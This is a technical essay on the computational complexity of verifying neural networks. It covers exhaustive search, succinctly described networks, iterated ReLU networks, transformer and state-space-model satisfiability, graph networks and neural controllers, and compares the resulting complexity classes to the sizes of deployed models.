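Exhaustive search over n binary inputs takes 2^n forward passes, and the number of operations in each pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A network with a billion weights and 20 binary inputs needs about a million passes, or 2 × 10^15 operations. A machine that does 10^15 operations a second finishes in two seconds. Adding one input bit doubles the work, as does doubling the number of weights.

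Another reason the new satisfiability algorithms don't speed up verification is that the usual method of turning a network into a 3SAT formula adds a variable for every gate. The 784-pixel network with 100 hidden units has at least a million gates when written as a circuit. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the new bound would have an exponent of about 700,000, compared with 784 for trying every image.

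With real-valued inputs, we count regions instead of inputs. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, point out that the 3SAT reduction needs more inputs as the formula grows, so it leaves open what happens when only the number of neurons grows. They use the region count described earlier to show that networks with one hidden layer can be verified in polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs. They prove the same for two-level lattice networks, which compute several linear functions, take the minimum within each of several groups, and output the largest of these minimums. However, a lattice network may need exponentially more neurons than a deep network that computes the same function, so converting a deep network to a lattice network first may not save time.

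*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* extends the region count to deeper networks. Inside each region of the first hidden layer, the inputs to the second layer are linear in the network's inputs, so the second layer's neurons cut that region into smaller ones in the same way. With d inputs, n neurons per layer and h hidden layers, verification takes about n^(hd) steps times a polynomial in the network's size.

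The ACAS Xu aircraft networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. Each layer cuts a region into at most 2,369,936 pieces, so there are at most about 2 × 10^38 regions. That is far fewer than the 10^48 possible inputs or the 2 × 10^90 activation patterns, but still too many to check one by one.

Verification would be much faster if the number of inputs, d, affected only a separate factor, as in 2^d × n^3, and not the exponent of n. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, that would take about 10^12 steps, compared with 10^30 for n^d. Theorists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT. In their paper on zonotopes, Froese, Grillo, Hertrich and Stargalla show that verification is probably not FPT, even with one hidden layer.

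Their proof starts from the problem of finding a clique with one vertex of each colour in a graph whose vertices have d colours. The network has one input per colour. Each vertex gets a number from a set such as {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}, in which no two pairs have the same sum. For each vertex, three ReLUs produce a spike of height 1 when the input for its colour equals its number. For each edge, three more produce a spike when the inputs for its endpoints' colours add up to the sum of the endpoints' numbers. With three colours, the output can reach 6, from three vertex spikes and three edge spikes, if the graph has a triangle with one vertex of each colour. Otherwise the output never exceeds 5.

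This clique problem is hard for the class W[1], which theorists believe is larger than FPT. ETH implies that the two classes differ, but they can differ even if ETH is false. The same paper used ETH to argue that the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d, and that conclusion doesn't follow if ETH is false.

SH still gives almost the same result. Suppose we split the s points of a 3-colouring problem into d groups. We make a vertex for each valid colouring of a group, and join vertices from different groups if their colourings don't clash. A clique with one vertex per group then gives a valid colouring of all s points. The resulting network has d inputs, and the logarithm of its size N is about proportional to s/d. If a verifier took N^(d^0.99) steps, we could choose d = √s and solve 3-colouring in about 2^(k × s^0.995) steps for some constant k, which SH rules out.

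When depth is unlimited, verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one real-valued input, because a single number can carry many digits. Suppose the input is 472. The function max(0, 2(x - t) + 1) - max(0, 2(x - t)) is 0 when x is at most t - 1/2 and 1 when x is at least t. Adding nine of these functions, with t = 100, 200, ..., 900, gives the first digit, 4. The network then subtracts 400 and repeats the process on 72 to get 7 and then 2. Later layers can use these digits as separate inputs to a formula. A long enough number could encode all 784 pixels of a black-and-white image in the same way.

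A network with a single 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible input values, which a machine that checks a billion a second can try in just over four seconds. With two such inputs, there are 64 bits in total, and trying every combination at the same rate would take about 585 years. For fixed-precision networks, the number of input bits is therefore a better guide to how long exhaustive search takes than the number of inputs.

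## Are a real model's weights a compact description of a much larger network?

Ordinary models store their weights one by one, and the usual ways of sharing or generating weights shrink the description by only a modest factor. The saving can become exponential when the same weights are applied over a very large number of steps. Verifying a feedforward network is in coNP when its description lists every weight, but if the stored weights briefly described an exponentially larger network, even a single forward pass could take exponential time.

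### A network whose weights come from a circuit

Suppose a network has 2^b neurons, each identified by a b-bit number. A small circuit W(i, j) returns the weight of the connection from neuron i to neuron j, or 0 if there is none, and a second small circuit returns each neuron's bias. Connections run only from lower-numbered neurons to higher-numbered ones. With b = 100, the network has about 1.3 × 10^30 neurons and up to 8 × 10^59 connections, although W may have only a few hundred gates.

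*A Superpolynomial Lower Bound on the Size of Uniform Non-constant-depth Threshold Circuits* (Koiran and Perifel, 2009) probably contains the closest published match. It covers large circuits whose descriptions a small circuit returns bit by bit. Some of the gates in the large circuits output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1, which makes them crude neurons.

The results below for ReLU networks are unpublished derivations, mostly from succinct circuit value. They assume that inputs are bits, arithmetic is exact, and each weight has at most polynomially many digits. The hardness proofs need only weights of -1, 0 and 1 and small integer biases.

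A single ReLU can act as a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 0. The formula is max(0, 1 - x - y). NOR gates alone can build any circuit, with at most three of them replacing each AND, OR or NOT gate. We can therefore turn any succinctly described circuit into a network:

1. Rewrite the large circuit with NOR gates. The small circuit D that describes it grows only slightly, because every gate of a given kind changes in the same way.
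2. Make each gate a neuron with bias 1.
3. To compute W(i, j), run D on j to find the gates that feed into gate j. Return -1 if i is one of them, and 0 otherwise.

A forward pass now computes the output of every gate, so finding the network's output is EXPTIME-hard. This problem is also in EXPTIME, for the same reason as succinct circuit value, so it is EXPTIME-complete. The values may grow to exponentially many digits, but arithmetic on them still takes only exponential time.

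Negative weights are unnecessary if neurons use a step function instead of a ReLU. *The complexity gap in the static analysis of cache accesses* extends the succinct circuit reduction to circuits without NOT gates. A step neuron that outputs 1 when its inputs sum to at least 2 computes AND, and one with a threshold of 1 computes OR, so weights of 0 and 1 are enough.

### Checking every input of such a network

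For this kind of network, checking every input is EXPTIME-complete, and so is running the network once. If the network has n input bits, we can check every input with 2^n forward passes. Each pass takes exponential time, so the total is still exponential, which puts verification in EXPTIME. Verification is also EXPTIME-hard, because the network might ignore its inputs, in which case checking all of them amounts to computing one output.

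Restricting the inputs to bits matters because a single real-valued input could have exponentially many digits, which an exponentially deep network could extract one at a time.

The problem probably becomes harder if the network has exponentially many input bits. A counterexample is then exponentially long, but a computer can still check it in exponential time. Deciding whether one exists is therefore in NEXP, and verifying that none exists is in coNEXP, the class of problems whose complements are in NEXP.

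To show that verification is also coNEXP-hard, we can use an encoding of Succinct 3SAT from Natarajan and Wright. Their circuit C takes the numbers of three variables and three bits that show which of them are negated, and outputs 1 if the formula contains that clause. We build an exponentially large version of the earlier network that counts a formula's false clauses:

- The input layer has one neuron for each of the 2^n variables.
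- The hidden layer has one ReLU for every conceivable clause.
- The output neuron adds up the hidden neurons, with weight 1 for each clause in the formula and weight 0 for the others.

As before, the output is at least 1 on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. W computes first-layer weights using only comparisons of variable numbers, and last-layer weights by running C. Verification is therefore coNEXP-complete even with a single hidden layer.

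### Why fewer layers make a forward pass easier

Suppose the network has n input bits and exponentially many neurons, but only polynomially many layers. We can compute its output with very little memory. To find a neuron's value, we go through each neuron that might feed into it in turn. We compute that neuron's value in the same way, multiply it by the connection's weight, add the result to a running total and discard the value. This needs only one counter and one running total per layer.

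For example, a network might have 2^100 neurons in 50 layers, with weights of -1, 0 and 1. Each layer multiplies the largest possible value by at most about 2^100, so the totals need about 5,000 bits. The calculation fits in about 32 kilobytes of memory, but it may take 2^5,000 steps because it repeatedly recomputes the same values. Working layer by layer would take about 2^200 steps but would require storing up to 2^100 values.

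Computing one forward pass is therefore in PSPACE, and so is checking all n-bit inputs, since the computer can reuse the same memory for each input. Both problems are also PSPACE-hard. A quantified formula with k variables unfolds into a tree with 2^k leaves, one for each setting of the variables. Each "for every" becomes a layer of ANDs, and each "there is" becomes a layer of ORs. The bias circuit evaluates the formula without its quantifiers at each leaf, and the forward pass determines whether the quantified formula is true.

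| Network described by a small circuit | One forward pass | Checking every input |
|---|---|---|
| n input bits, polynomially many layers | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| n input bits, exponentially many layers | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Exponentially many input bits | Depends on the number of layers | coNEXP-complete |

Even a very shallow network of this kind can be hard to run. If one neuron adds up the outputs of a circuit on all 2^b labels, its value is the number of inputs on which that circuit outputs 1, so computing it is #P-hard. Koiran and Perifel show that such counting is the only obstacle at a fixed depth, because if PP equalled P, a computer could evaluate their threshold circuits in time polynomial in the logarithm of the number of gates. Exponentially deep networks would still take exponential time, because the time hierarchy theorem holds whether or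 not PP equals P.

Combining two layers into one can also be difficult. Without ReLUs, this means multiplying two weight matrices, and each entry of the product is a sum over exponentially many neurons. The blog post *and to make a long story short* (2011) considers matrices for which a small circuit can count the 1s up to any position. Even for these matrices, it leaves open whether the product of two always has a similar circuit.

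### How large is the description of a real model?

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, explains the usual estimate of how much computation a transformer does. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token.

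A dense model with a trillion weights does about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. At 16 bits per weight, its description is 1.6 × 10^13 bits long (2 terabytes), or about 8 bits per operation. If we count logic gates instead and allow a thousand for each weight's arithmetic, one token takes about 10^15 gates, or about 60 per stored bit. Either way, the computation and the description differ in size by a constant factor.

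An exponentially compressed description would be far shorter. Since 40-bit numbers can label a trillion weights, its size would be polynomial in 40, for instance 40^3 = 64,000 bits. There are at most 2^64,000 descriptions of that length, but 2^(1.6 × 10^13) ways to set the weights, so almost no setting has one. Training does not choose weights at random, so this count doesn't rule out a short description of a trained model, but we would need a reason to expect one.

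A short training program, together with its data and random seed, determines all the weights, but this does not establish that a compact W exists. The data may be very long, and W must return any single weight quickly, whereas rerunning the training to find one weight takes as long as finding them all.

Some models have even more description per operation. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its blocks of weights, called experts. The model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) has 128 experts in each mixture layer and sends each token through 6 of them, plus one that all tokens share. It stores 31.75 billion weights but uses about 3.31 billion per token, which takes about 6.6 billion operations. It therefore stores nearly five weights for each operation it performs on a token.

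### Convolution, repeated layers and weight generators

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. One network in *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) has layers with 16 values at each of 32 by 32 positions. The filters in one of these layers cover 3 by 3 patches and contain 2,304 weights in total, which the network uses at all 1,024 positions. A fully connected layer that did the same calculation would have about 268 million weights, more than 99% of them zero.

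This fits the definition of a circuit-generated network. W can compute the positions of two neurons from their numbers, return 0 if they are too far apart, and otherwise look up one of the 2,304 stored weights. But the network grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. It could be exponentially larger than its filters only if the image had exponentially many pixels, all of which someone would have to supply as input.

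Other models run the same layers several times. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) compares transformers that all perform 20 layers of computation per token. In the most repetitive design, the first two and last two layers run once, and a block of two layers in between runs eight times. This design has about 31% of the weights of an ordinary 20-layer model of the same width. The figure is 41% with four repetitions and 61% with two.

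Repeating a block is also less useful than adding new layers. Across 116 training runs, Schwethelm and colleagues found that a block run r times was equivalent to about r^0.46 separate blocks, or 2.6 blocks for eight runs. A model with 410 million weights and four repetitions performed about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million weights, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

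Some papers report larger savings. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 3.5 billion weights using as much compute as a model with 50 billion. This took up to 50 repetitions, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each one requires a full pass through the repeated block. *Looped World Models* (2026) reports that another family of repeated-layer language models used their weights two to three times more efficiently. It also cites an experiment in which such models, with under 10% of the weights, matched ordinary transformers on the narrower task of learning from examples in the input.

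A third approach is to train a small network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the weights of a larger one. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, Ha and colleagues used a 4,240-parameter generator to produce 12,544 weights from a four-number code. Accuracy was 99.24%, compared with 99.28% for the ordinary network. For a deeper network that classified colour photographs, they cut the number of parameters from 2.236 million to 0.148 million, but the error rate rose from 5.66% to 7.23%.

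*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) notes that the size of a generator shared by all layers doesn't depend on the number of layers. But each layer still needs its own code. In the photograph experiment, the generator produced each block of 2,304 weights from a 64-number code, so the compression could never exceed a factor of 2,304/64 = 36, however many layers we added.

The closest thing to W in practice is HyperNEAT, an earlier method in which a small network takes a connection's coordinates and returns its weight. Adding one bit to a coordinate doubles the number of positions it can distinguish, so the network being described can in principle be exponentially larger than the small one. Ha and colleagues note that most published results with this and related methods were small in scale. Using the larger network would still require computing all its weights.

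For language models, *HyperZip* (2026) describes generating all 10^9 to 10^11 weights directly as needing too many resources to be practical. Researchers instead generate low-rank updates, which change a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin ones. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, for example, two thin matrices with 16 columns each contain 262,144 numbers in total, compared with 67 million in a full update. The original matrix must still be stored in full.

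| Method | Example | Saving | How the saving grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 2,304 weights used at 1,024 positions | 1,024 times | Polynomial, with the number of pixels |
| Repeated layers | Two layers run eight times in a 20-layer model | 3.2 times | Constant for a fixed number of repetitions |
| More repetitions | 3.5 billion weights at the cost of 50 billion | 14 times | Constant for a fixed number of repetitions |
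| Weight generator | 2.236 million parameters reduced to 0.148 million | 15 times | Constant, at most 36 times |
| Low-rank update | 67 million numbers from 262,144 | 256 times | Polynomial, with the width of the matrix |

If the saving were exponential, doubling the size of the network would add only a little to its description. None of the examples in the table saves nearly that much. Each network, written out in full, would be larger than its description by a constant or polynomial factor, so verifying it would still be in coNP.

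### Running the same weights for many steps

Unlike the other quantities, the number of repetitions need not be part of the weights. A program can run the same model for ten steps or for 2^100 steps, and writing down the larger number takes only about 100 binary digits.

We can unroll such a run into a feedforward network with one copy of the model per step. A small circuit describes this network by splitting each neuron's number into a step and a place within the copy, then looking up the stored weight. After 2^100 steps, the unrolled network is exponentially deep, but the model still has the same number of weights.

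Even simple recurrent networks can make use of exponentially many steps. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) builds small circuits, in which each neuron has at most six connections, that contain a counter running for that long. Programs with loops have a similar advantage over circuits. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (2021) constructs a function that one program of fixed length computes for every input size n, while any circuit for inputs of size n needs a description of length at least 2^n.

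Language models reuse their weights because they run once for every token they read or write. A dense model with a trillion weights does about 2 × 10^18 operations over a million tokens, or two million per weight. Attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with earlier ones, adds work that needs no extra weights. How To Scale Your Model calculates that, in a typical design 8,192 units wide, attention takes as much computation as the rest of the layer once the text reaches about 65,000 tokens.

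In an ordinary transformer, a longer text adds computation but no more layers between a token and the next prediction. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) changes this by feeding the model's final state back in at every token, so the chain of calculations grows with the text while the computation per token stays fixed. An eight-layer version of this model learned to track whether a count was odd or even on texts far longer than its training texts, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer did no better than chance on those longer texts. An ordinary transformer can also build a longer chain by writing tokens and reading them back.

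The amount of memory carried from step to step matters too. If the state has a fixed size, predicting the result after 2^n steps is in PSPACE, as it is for a circuit whose output is fed back in as input. The computation table behind the EXPTIME theorem repeats one small rule across exponentially many cells as well as exponentially many steps. To match that, a model would need memory that also grows exponentially, such as a text it keeps extending and can read back.

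If we fix a limit of a million tokens and write it in unary, the unrolled network is only polynomially larger than the description, and verifying a pointwise property of the network is in coNP. Harder complexity classes apply when the limit is written in binary or when there is no limit.

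## When does verification become harder than coNP?

If a network runs repeatedly on its own output, verifying it can be coNEXP-complete or even undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Verifying transformers, state space models and graph networks is also harder than coNP when their inputs aren't kept short. The networks in these proofs can be small and simple. The difficulty depends mostly on the limit on the length of a run or an input, and on whether we write that limit in unary or binary.

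Unlike a coNP-complete problem, a coNEXP-complete one provably has no polynomial-time method, because coNEXP contains EXPTIME.

### One small network, applied many times

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied ReLU networks with four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons per layer. All four values stay between 0 and 1, and the output of each pass becomes the input of the next. The question is whether some starting point in one box leads to a point in another box within T passes. The answer's complexity depends on how the question gives T:

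| Limit on the number of passes | Can the network reach the target? | Does it always avoid the target? |
|---|---|---|
| T in unary | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| T in binary | NEXP-complete | coNEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The proof turns any Turing machine into such a network, which simulates each step of the machine in a fixed number of passes. The network must store the whole tape in its four numbers. An ordinary binary fraction can't encode the tape because 0.0111... and 0.1000... are the same number, so two different tapes could have the same encoding. Reading the first bit would also require the network's output to jump from 0 to 1 when the fraction reaches 1/2, and a ReLU network's output is continuous.

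Bournez and colleagues use an encoding that goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag in 1991. They write the tape in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for a 1. Numbers that start with the digit 1 then lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and numbers that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. In the gap between these ranges, the network has room to change its output gradually:

first digit = 1 + 8 max(0, x - 1/2) - 8 max(0, x - 3/4)

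Multiplying x by 4 and subtracting the first digit removes that digit and moves the others forward. For a tape that starts with 0, 1, 1 (leaving out the rest of the tape), this gives:

| x | x in base 4 | First digit | Bit on the tape | 4x minus the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31/64 | 0.133 | 1 | 0 | 15/16 |
| 15/16 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3/4 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

To put a digit d back at the front of x, the network computes (x + d)/4. The network's first number holds the tape to the left of the head, starting with the nearest cell. The second holds the machine's current state, followed by the rest of the tape. When the head moves right, the network takes a digit off the tape in the second number and puts one on the front of the first. The third number is scratch space.

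### Starting points that are not tapes

Verification covers every point in the starting box, and almost none of these points encodes a tape. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, but the encoding uses the digits 1 and 3. From such a point, the network might reach the target for reasons unrelated to the machine, and the reduction would then give the wrong answer.

No network can first repair the input by converting every invalid input into a valid encoding. A network computes a continuous function, and valid encodings are separated by gaps, so if it maps every point of a box to a valid encoding, it must map them all to the same one.

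Bournez and colleagues therefore detect bad inputs instead of repairing them. Before each step, the network computes an error from the digits it is about to read. The error is 0 if they are all 1s and 3s, and positive otherwise. The fourth number keeps the largest error so far, so it never decreases. If the first number starts at 1/8, the error is 1/2 and the fourth number stays at 1/2 or above. Every point in the target box has 0 as its fourth number, so this run never reaches it.

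The network checks only the leading digits at each step because no finite network could check every digit at once. This is enough because a digit that the machine never reads cannot affect the result.

### Why the free starting point matters

When T is written in binary, the freedom to choose the starting point raises the problem from EXPTIME to NEXP. If the starting point were fixed, the problem would be EXPTIME-complete, since running a network for 2^100 passes takes exponential time. But when we can choose it, its digits can encode any tape. A machine can read up to about 10^30 digits in 2^100 steps, so choosing the starting point amounts to making an exponentially long guess of about 10^30 bits.

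The hardness proof uses Succinct 3SAT. The starting point encodes a value for every variable of the exponentially long formula, and the machine then checks the clauses and accepts if all of them are true. Although the network has only four inputs, one of them can encode an exponentially long string.

If T has no limit, verification is undecidable even for a single fixed starting point, because an algorithm for it could determine whether any given program ever stops. It is also undecidable for one particular network if the starting point can vary, because that network can simulate a universal Turing machine, which runs whatever program is on its tape.

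If T is written in unary, the unrolled run is an ordinary feedforward network that is only polynomially larger and still has width 4. Verifying a single pass of a width-4 network is therefore coNP-complete. Bournez and colleagues report that networks of width 1 can be verified in polynomial time, that verification is hard at width 3, and that the width-2 case is open.

The NEXP and undecidability results also need numbers of unlimited precision. Each shift of the tape multiplies any error by 4, so an error of 10^-60 grows to more than 1 after 100 shifts. With 32-bit numbers, each of the four values can hold only 16 base-4 digits. The network's state is then 128 bits, and reachability for a state of fixed size is in PSPACE.

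Bournez and colleagues also believe that bounded reachability would be easier for networks that never increase the distance between two points, because such networks could not shift the tape. Some designs enforce this limit on distance.

### A text can contain a whole computation

A transformer reads inputs of variable length, so the limit on the text's length can play the same role as T. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts at least one. This covers many verification questions. For example, to prove that a filter never accepts a message in which a key lacks its value, we check whether it accepts such a message.

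The results match those for repeated networks. The problem is NP-complete if the length limit is written in unary, NEXP-complete if it is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit.

These results depend on how the transformer's attention works. At each position, attention scores the other positions and takes a weighted average of what they contain. Most real transformers use softmax, which gives every visible position some weight. The hardness proofs of Sälzer and colleagues use hardmax, which splits the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. A small ReLU network can adjust the scores. The encoding of each position i also includes the number i and the sum 0 + 1 + ... + i.

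The undecidability proof uses a puzzle with square tiles whose coloured edges must match where they touch. We can choose the tiles so that every correct arrangement encodes the computation table of a Turing machine, with one row per step. The input text lists the tiles row by row, and the transformer accepts it if they all fit together.

The rows form a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the next, and so on. The sums 0 + 1 + ... + i therefore mark the ends of the rows, which helps attention find the tile that belongs next to the current one. The text already contains the machine's whole computation, so the transformer only has to use attention to check that neighbouring tiles match, without running the machine itself. This means that limiting the length of the text also limits how long the machine can run.

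Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits of precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, which is about 20 bits for a million tokens. Some other undecidability proofs rely on unlimited precision. If the number of bits is fixed, the problem becomes decidable. It is in NEXP when the position information repeats periodically, and NEXP-hard when that information can take any form.

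### Small transformers that count very high

Verification can be even harder with a simpler kind of attention. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether a transformer with such attention accepts at least one text, of any length, is EXPSPACE-complete. Each position copies information only from the position with the highest score, with ties going to either the leftmost or the rightmost. A layer can also restrict attention to earlier positions, as language models do. Positions aren't numbered, and the hardness proof needs only integers with a fixed number of bits.

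The construction starts with a transformer that accepts only texts of this form:

0000a#0001b#0010a# ... #1111b#

Each block contains a 4-bit counter, a letter and a # sign. At each #, the transformer uses attention to find the previous # and compare the two counters, and it rejects the text unless the counter has gone up by 1. In the same way, it compares each letter with the previous letter to check that the two may stand next to each other. The shortest accepted text has 16 blocks of 6 symbols, or 96 symbols. A 20-bit counter needs only a slightly larger transformer, but the shortest accepted text then has about 23 million symbols.

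In the full proof, the text encodes a tile puzzle, with one row for each run through the counter. The counter value is the column number, so to compare a tile with its neighbour in the previous row, attention retrieves the most recent block with the same counter value. A transformer with an n-bit counter can therefore check any number of rows of 2^n tiles. This is enough to check any computation that uses 2^n cells of memory, so the problem is EXPSPACE-hard.

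Suppose the machine treats its 2^n cells as one binary counter and stops after counting from all 0s to all 1s. It takes at least 2^(2^n) steps, and each step adds a row to the text. For n = 10, the shortest text that the transformer accepts has more than 10^308 symbols, although the transformer's size is only polynomial in n. Nobody could store a text that long. The transformer rejects every text of up to a million symbols.

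The result depends on details of the attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the problem is in NEXP if each position attends only to earlier positions and ties always go to the leftmost one. With this tie-breaking, a tile in the construction above would attend to its column in the first row instead of the previous row. They leave open how concisely softmax transformers with fixed precision can describe such texts.

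### Models that remember only a fixed amount

State space models are an alternative to transformers that process a text one token at a time. Each layer keeps a list of numbers, called its state. For every token, the layer multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a term that depends on the token. In a time-invariant model, the matrix is the same for every token. In a diagonal model, the matrix scales each number in the state separately, and the scaling can depend on the token.

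Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, asked whether such a model accepts any text:

| Restriction | Time-invariant model | Diagonal model |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited precision | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the text length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Text length limited, in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
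| Text length limited, in binary | NP-hard, in NEXP | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |
| Constant bit width | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Bit width given in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Bit width given in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

The undecidability proof uses a machine with two counters instead of a tape. Such a machine is as powerful as a Turing machine. The text lists the machine's steps, and the model stores the two counters in its state and updates them by adding or subtracting 1. A small ReLU network checks that each step is allowed, for example that the machine never lowers a counter that is already at 0.

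This can't work at fixed precision, because the counters would overflow. Suppose a model has 2 layers, each with a state of ten 8-bit numbers. The model's full state then has 160 bits, so it can take at most 2^160 values. If the model is in the same state at two points in an accepted text, we can cut everything between them and the model will still accept the text. The shortest accepted text is therefore at most exponentially long. A computer can check whether an accepted text exists by guessing it token by token, storing only the current state and the number of tokens so far, which puts the problem in PSPACE.

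A transformer has no such fixed-size summary, since it can attend to any earlier token. Verifying constant-precision transformers can therefore be EXPSPACE-complete, while the corresponding problem for state space models is in PSPACE. In a related result, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that some sets of texts that a small transformer can recognise require an exponentially larger recurrent network.

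Where the table gives two classes, the exact complexity is open. The lower bounds are stronger for diagonal models because their scaling can depend on the token. To check that "p holds until q", a diagonal model can store a 1 and multiply it by 0 as soon as p fails. A time-invariant model multiplies by the same matrix for every token, so the proof of the stronger bounds doesn't apply to it. Alsmann and Lange don't show whether the problem is easier for time-invariant models.

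A graph neural network takes a whole graph as input, and each vertex repeatedly adds up information from its neighbours. A typical property to verify is that the network always flags an account as a bot if it sends at least 100 messages a minute, whatever the rest of the social network looks like. Verification is PSPACE-complete when the numbers have fixed width (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025, *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*). *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) shows that verification becomes coNEXP-complete with a global readout, which gives every vertex a sum over the entire graph. The same paper shows that limiting the number of vertices in a counterexample makes the problem coNP-complete.

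### Controllers and their surroundings

A network that controls a machine also runs repeatedly, but its surroundings determine part of each new input. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues model an agent that uses a ReLU network to choose its actions. They treat one step, a fixed number of steps and arbitrarily many steps as separate problems.

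In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020), Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues prove that verifying reachability properties is undecidable for agents in environments that can react in more than one way. They then limit the number of steps and use a logic that can describe branching futures. For example, it can express that whatever happens in the next five steps, the agent will still have some way to reach safety within another ten. Verifying such properties is in coNEXP and is PSPACE-hard.

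Undecidability requires infinitely many possible states, since otherwise a computer could search them all. On real hardware, the controller and a digital model of its surroundings have some fixed number n of bits between them. If small circuits describe how the state changes and which states are bad, the complexity of deciding whether the system can stay out of the bad states depends on who still has choices to make:

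| Who can choose? | Polynomially many steps | Any number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the start and all reactions are fixed | In P | PSPACE-complete |
| Only the environment | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The controller and the environment in turn | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

The right-hand column also applies to a step limit written in binary. With n bits there are only 2^n states, so if the environment can force a bad state at all, it can do so within 2^n rounds.

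To solve the game in the last row, a computer can list all the states and mark the bad ones. It then marks every state in which, whatever the controller does, the environment has a reply that leads to a marked state. It repeats this step until no new states are marked. The controller can stay safe if and only if play starts in a state that remains unmarked. There are at most 2^n rounds, so this takes exponential time.

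The game is also EXPTIME-hard, because two players can check an exponentially large computation table without writing it down. For example, the machine from earlier flips the bits 1, 0, 1 from left to right. If the controller claims that cell 3 contains 0 after step 3, it has to justify this by stating that after step 2, cells 2, 3 and 4 contained a 1, a 1 with the head on it, and a blank. This follows the machine's rule, since the head flips the 1 to a 0. The environment then picks one of these three cells, and the controller has to justify its contents in the same way. When they reach the top row, they compare the last claim with the machine's input. The controller ends up in a bad state if this claim is wrong or if the controller has broken a rule.

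If the original claim is true, the controller can give correct cells at every step and stay safe. If the claim is false, every justification contains at least one false cell, because three correct cells would have produced a different result. The environment can then pick a false cell each time and eventually expose the error in the top row.

A position in this game consists of a step number, a cell number and the claimed contents of at most three cells. For a computation of 2^100 steps, this takes a few hundred bits. The environment must be free to pick any cell, because otherwise the controller could make a false claim about a cell that nobody would check.

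A trained controller's behavior is fixed, so verifying it is in PSPACE, and some cases are easier. Suppose a tank overflows at a level of 100, and we want to prove that its controller prevents this. If the level starts between 20 and 80, and every step from a level in that range stays in that range, the tank never overflows. Such a range is called an invariant. Checking a proposed invariant is in coNP, because a single step that leaves the range refutes it. A valid invariant still rules out overflow in runs of any length.

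The difficulty is finding an invariant. If the system is safe, the set of all states it can reach is an invariant, but this set may be too irregular for any small circuit to describe. If every safe system had a small invariant, we could prove safety by guessing a circuit and checking it on every state. PSPACE would then equal Σ2, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) presents a framework for verifying agents that have memory and observe only part of their environment. The framework handles runs of both bounded and unbounded length.

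### Which limit fits a deployed model?

Alsmann and Lange explain the difference between unary and binary limits in terms of resources. The space for the text or the numbers is already there with a unary limit, but with a binary limit we know only how much space we may use and still have to construct it.

The context window of a deployed transformer fits the unary description. The model stores intermediate results for every token in the window, so memory use grows with each token. Adding 80 binary digits raises the limit from about a million tokens to 2^100, but the hardware would need about 10^24 times as much memory.

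The limit is also small compared with the rest of the question, which includes all the model's weights. A million unary marks add almost nothing to a trillion weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a counterexample of a million tokens takes about 17 million bits, or 2 megabytes. If the model picks some of its tokens at random, the counterexample also lists those picks. Running the model on the counterexample confirms the failure. Verifying a pointwise property for every text that fits in the window is therefore in coNP, although there are about 10^5,000,000 such texts.

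The same comparison holds for fairly long runs. A large model that generates 100 tokens a second for a year produces about 3.2 billion tokens, far fewer than the number of bits in its weights.

For small controllers that make many decisions, it makes more sense to ask about runs of any length, which leads to PSPACE. Each ACAS Xu aircraft network, for example, has about 13,000 weights and biases, or roughly 430,000 bits at 32 bits each. A controller of that size making ten decisions a second would make about 315 million in a year, so unrolling the whole year into one feedforward network would require 315 million copies of the controller.

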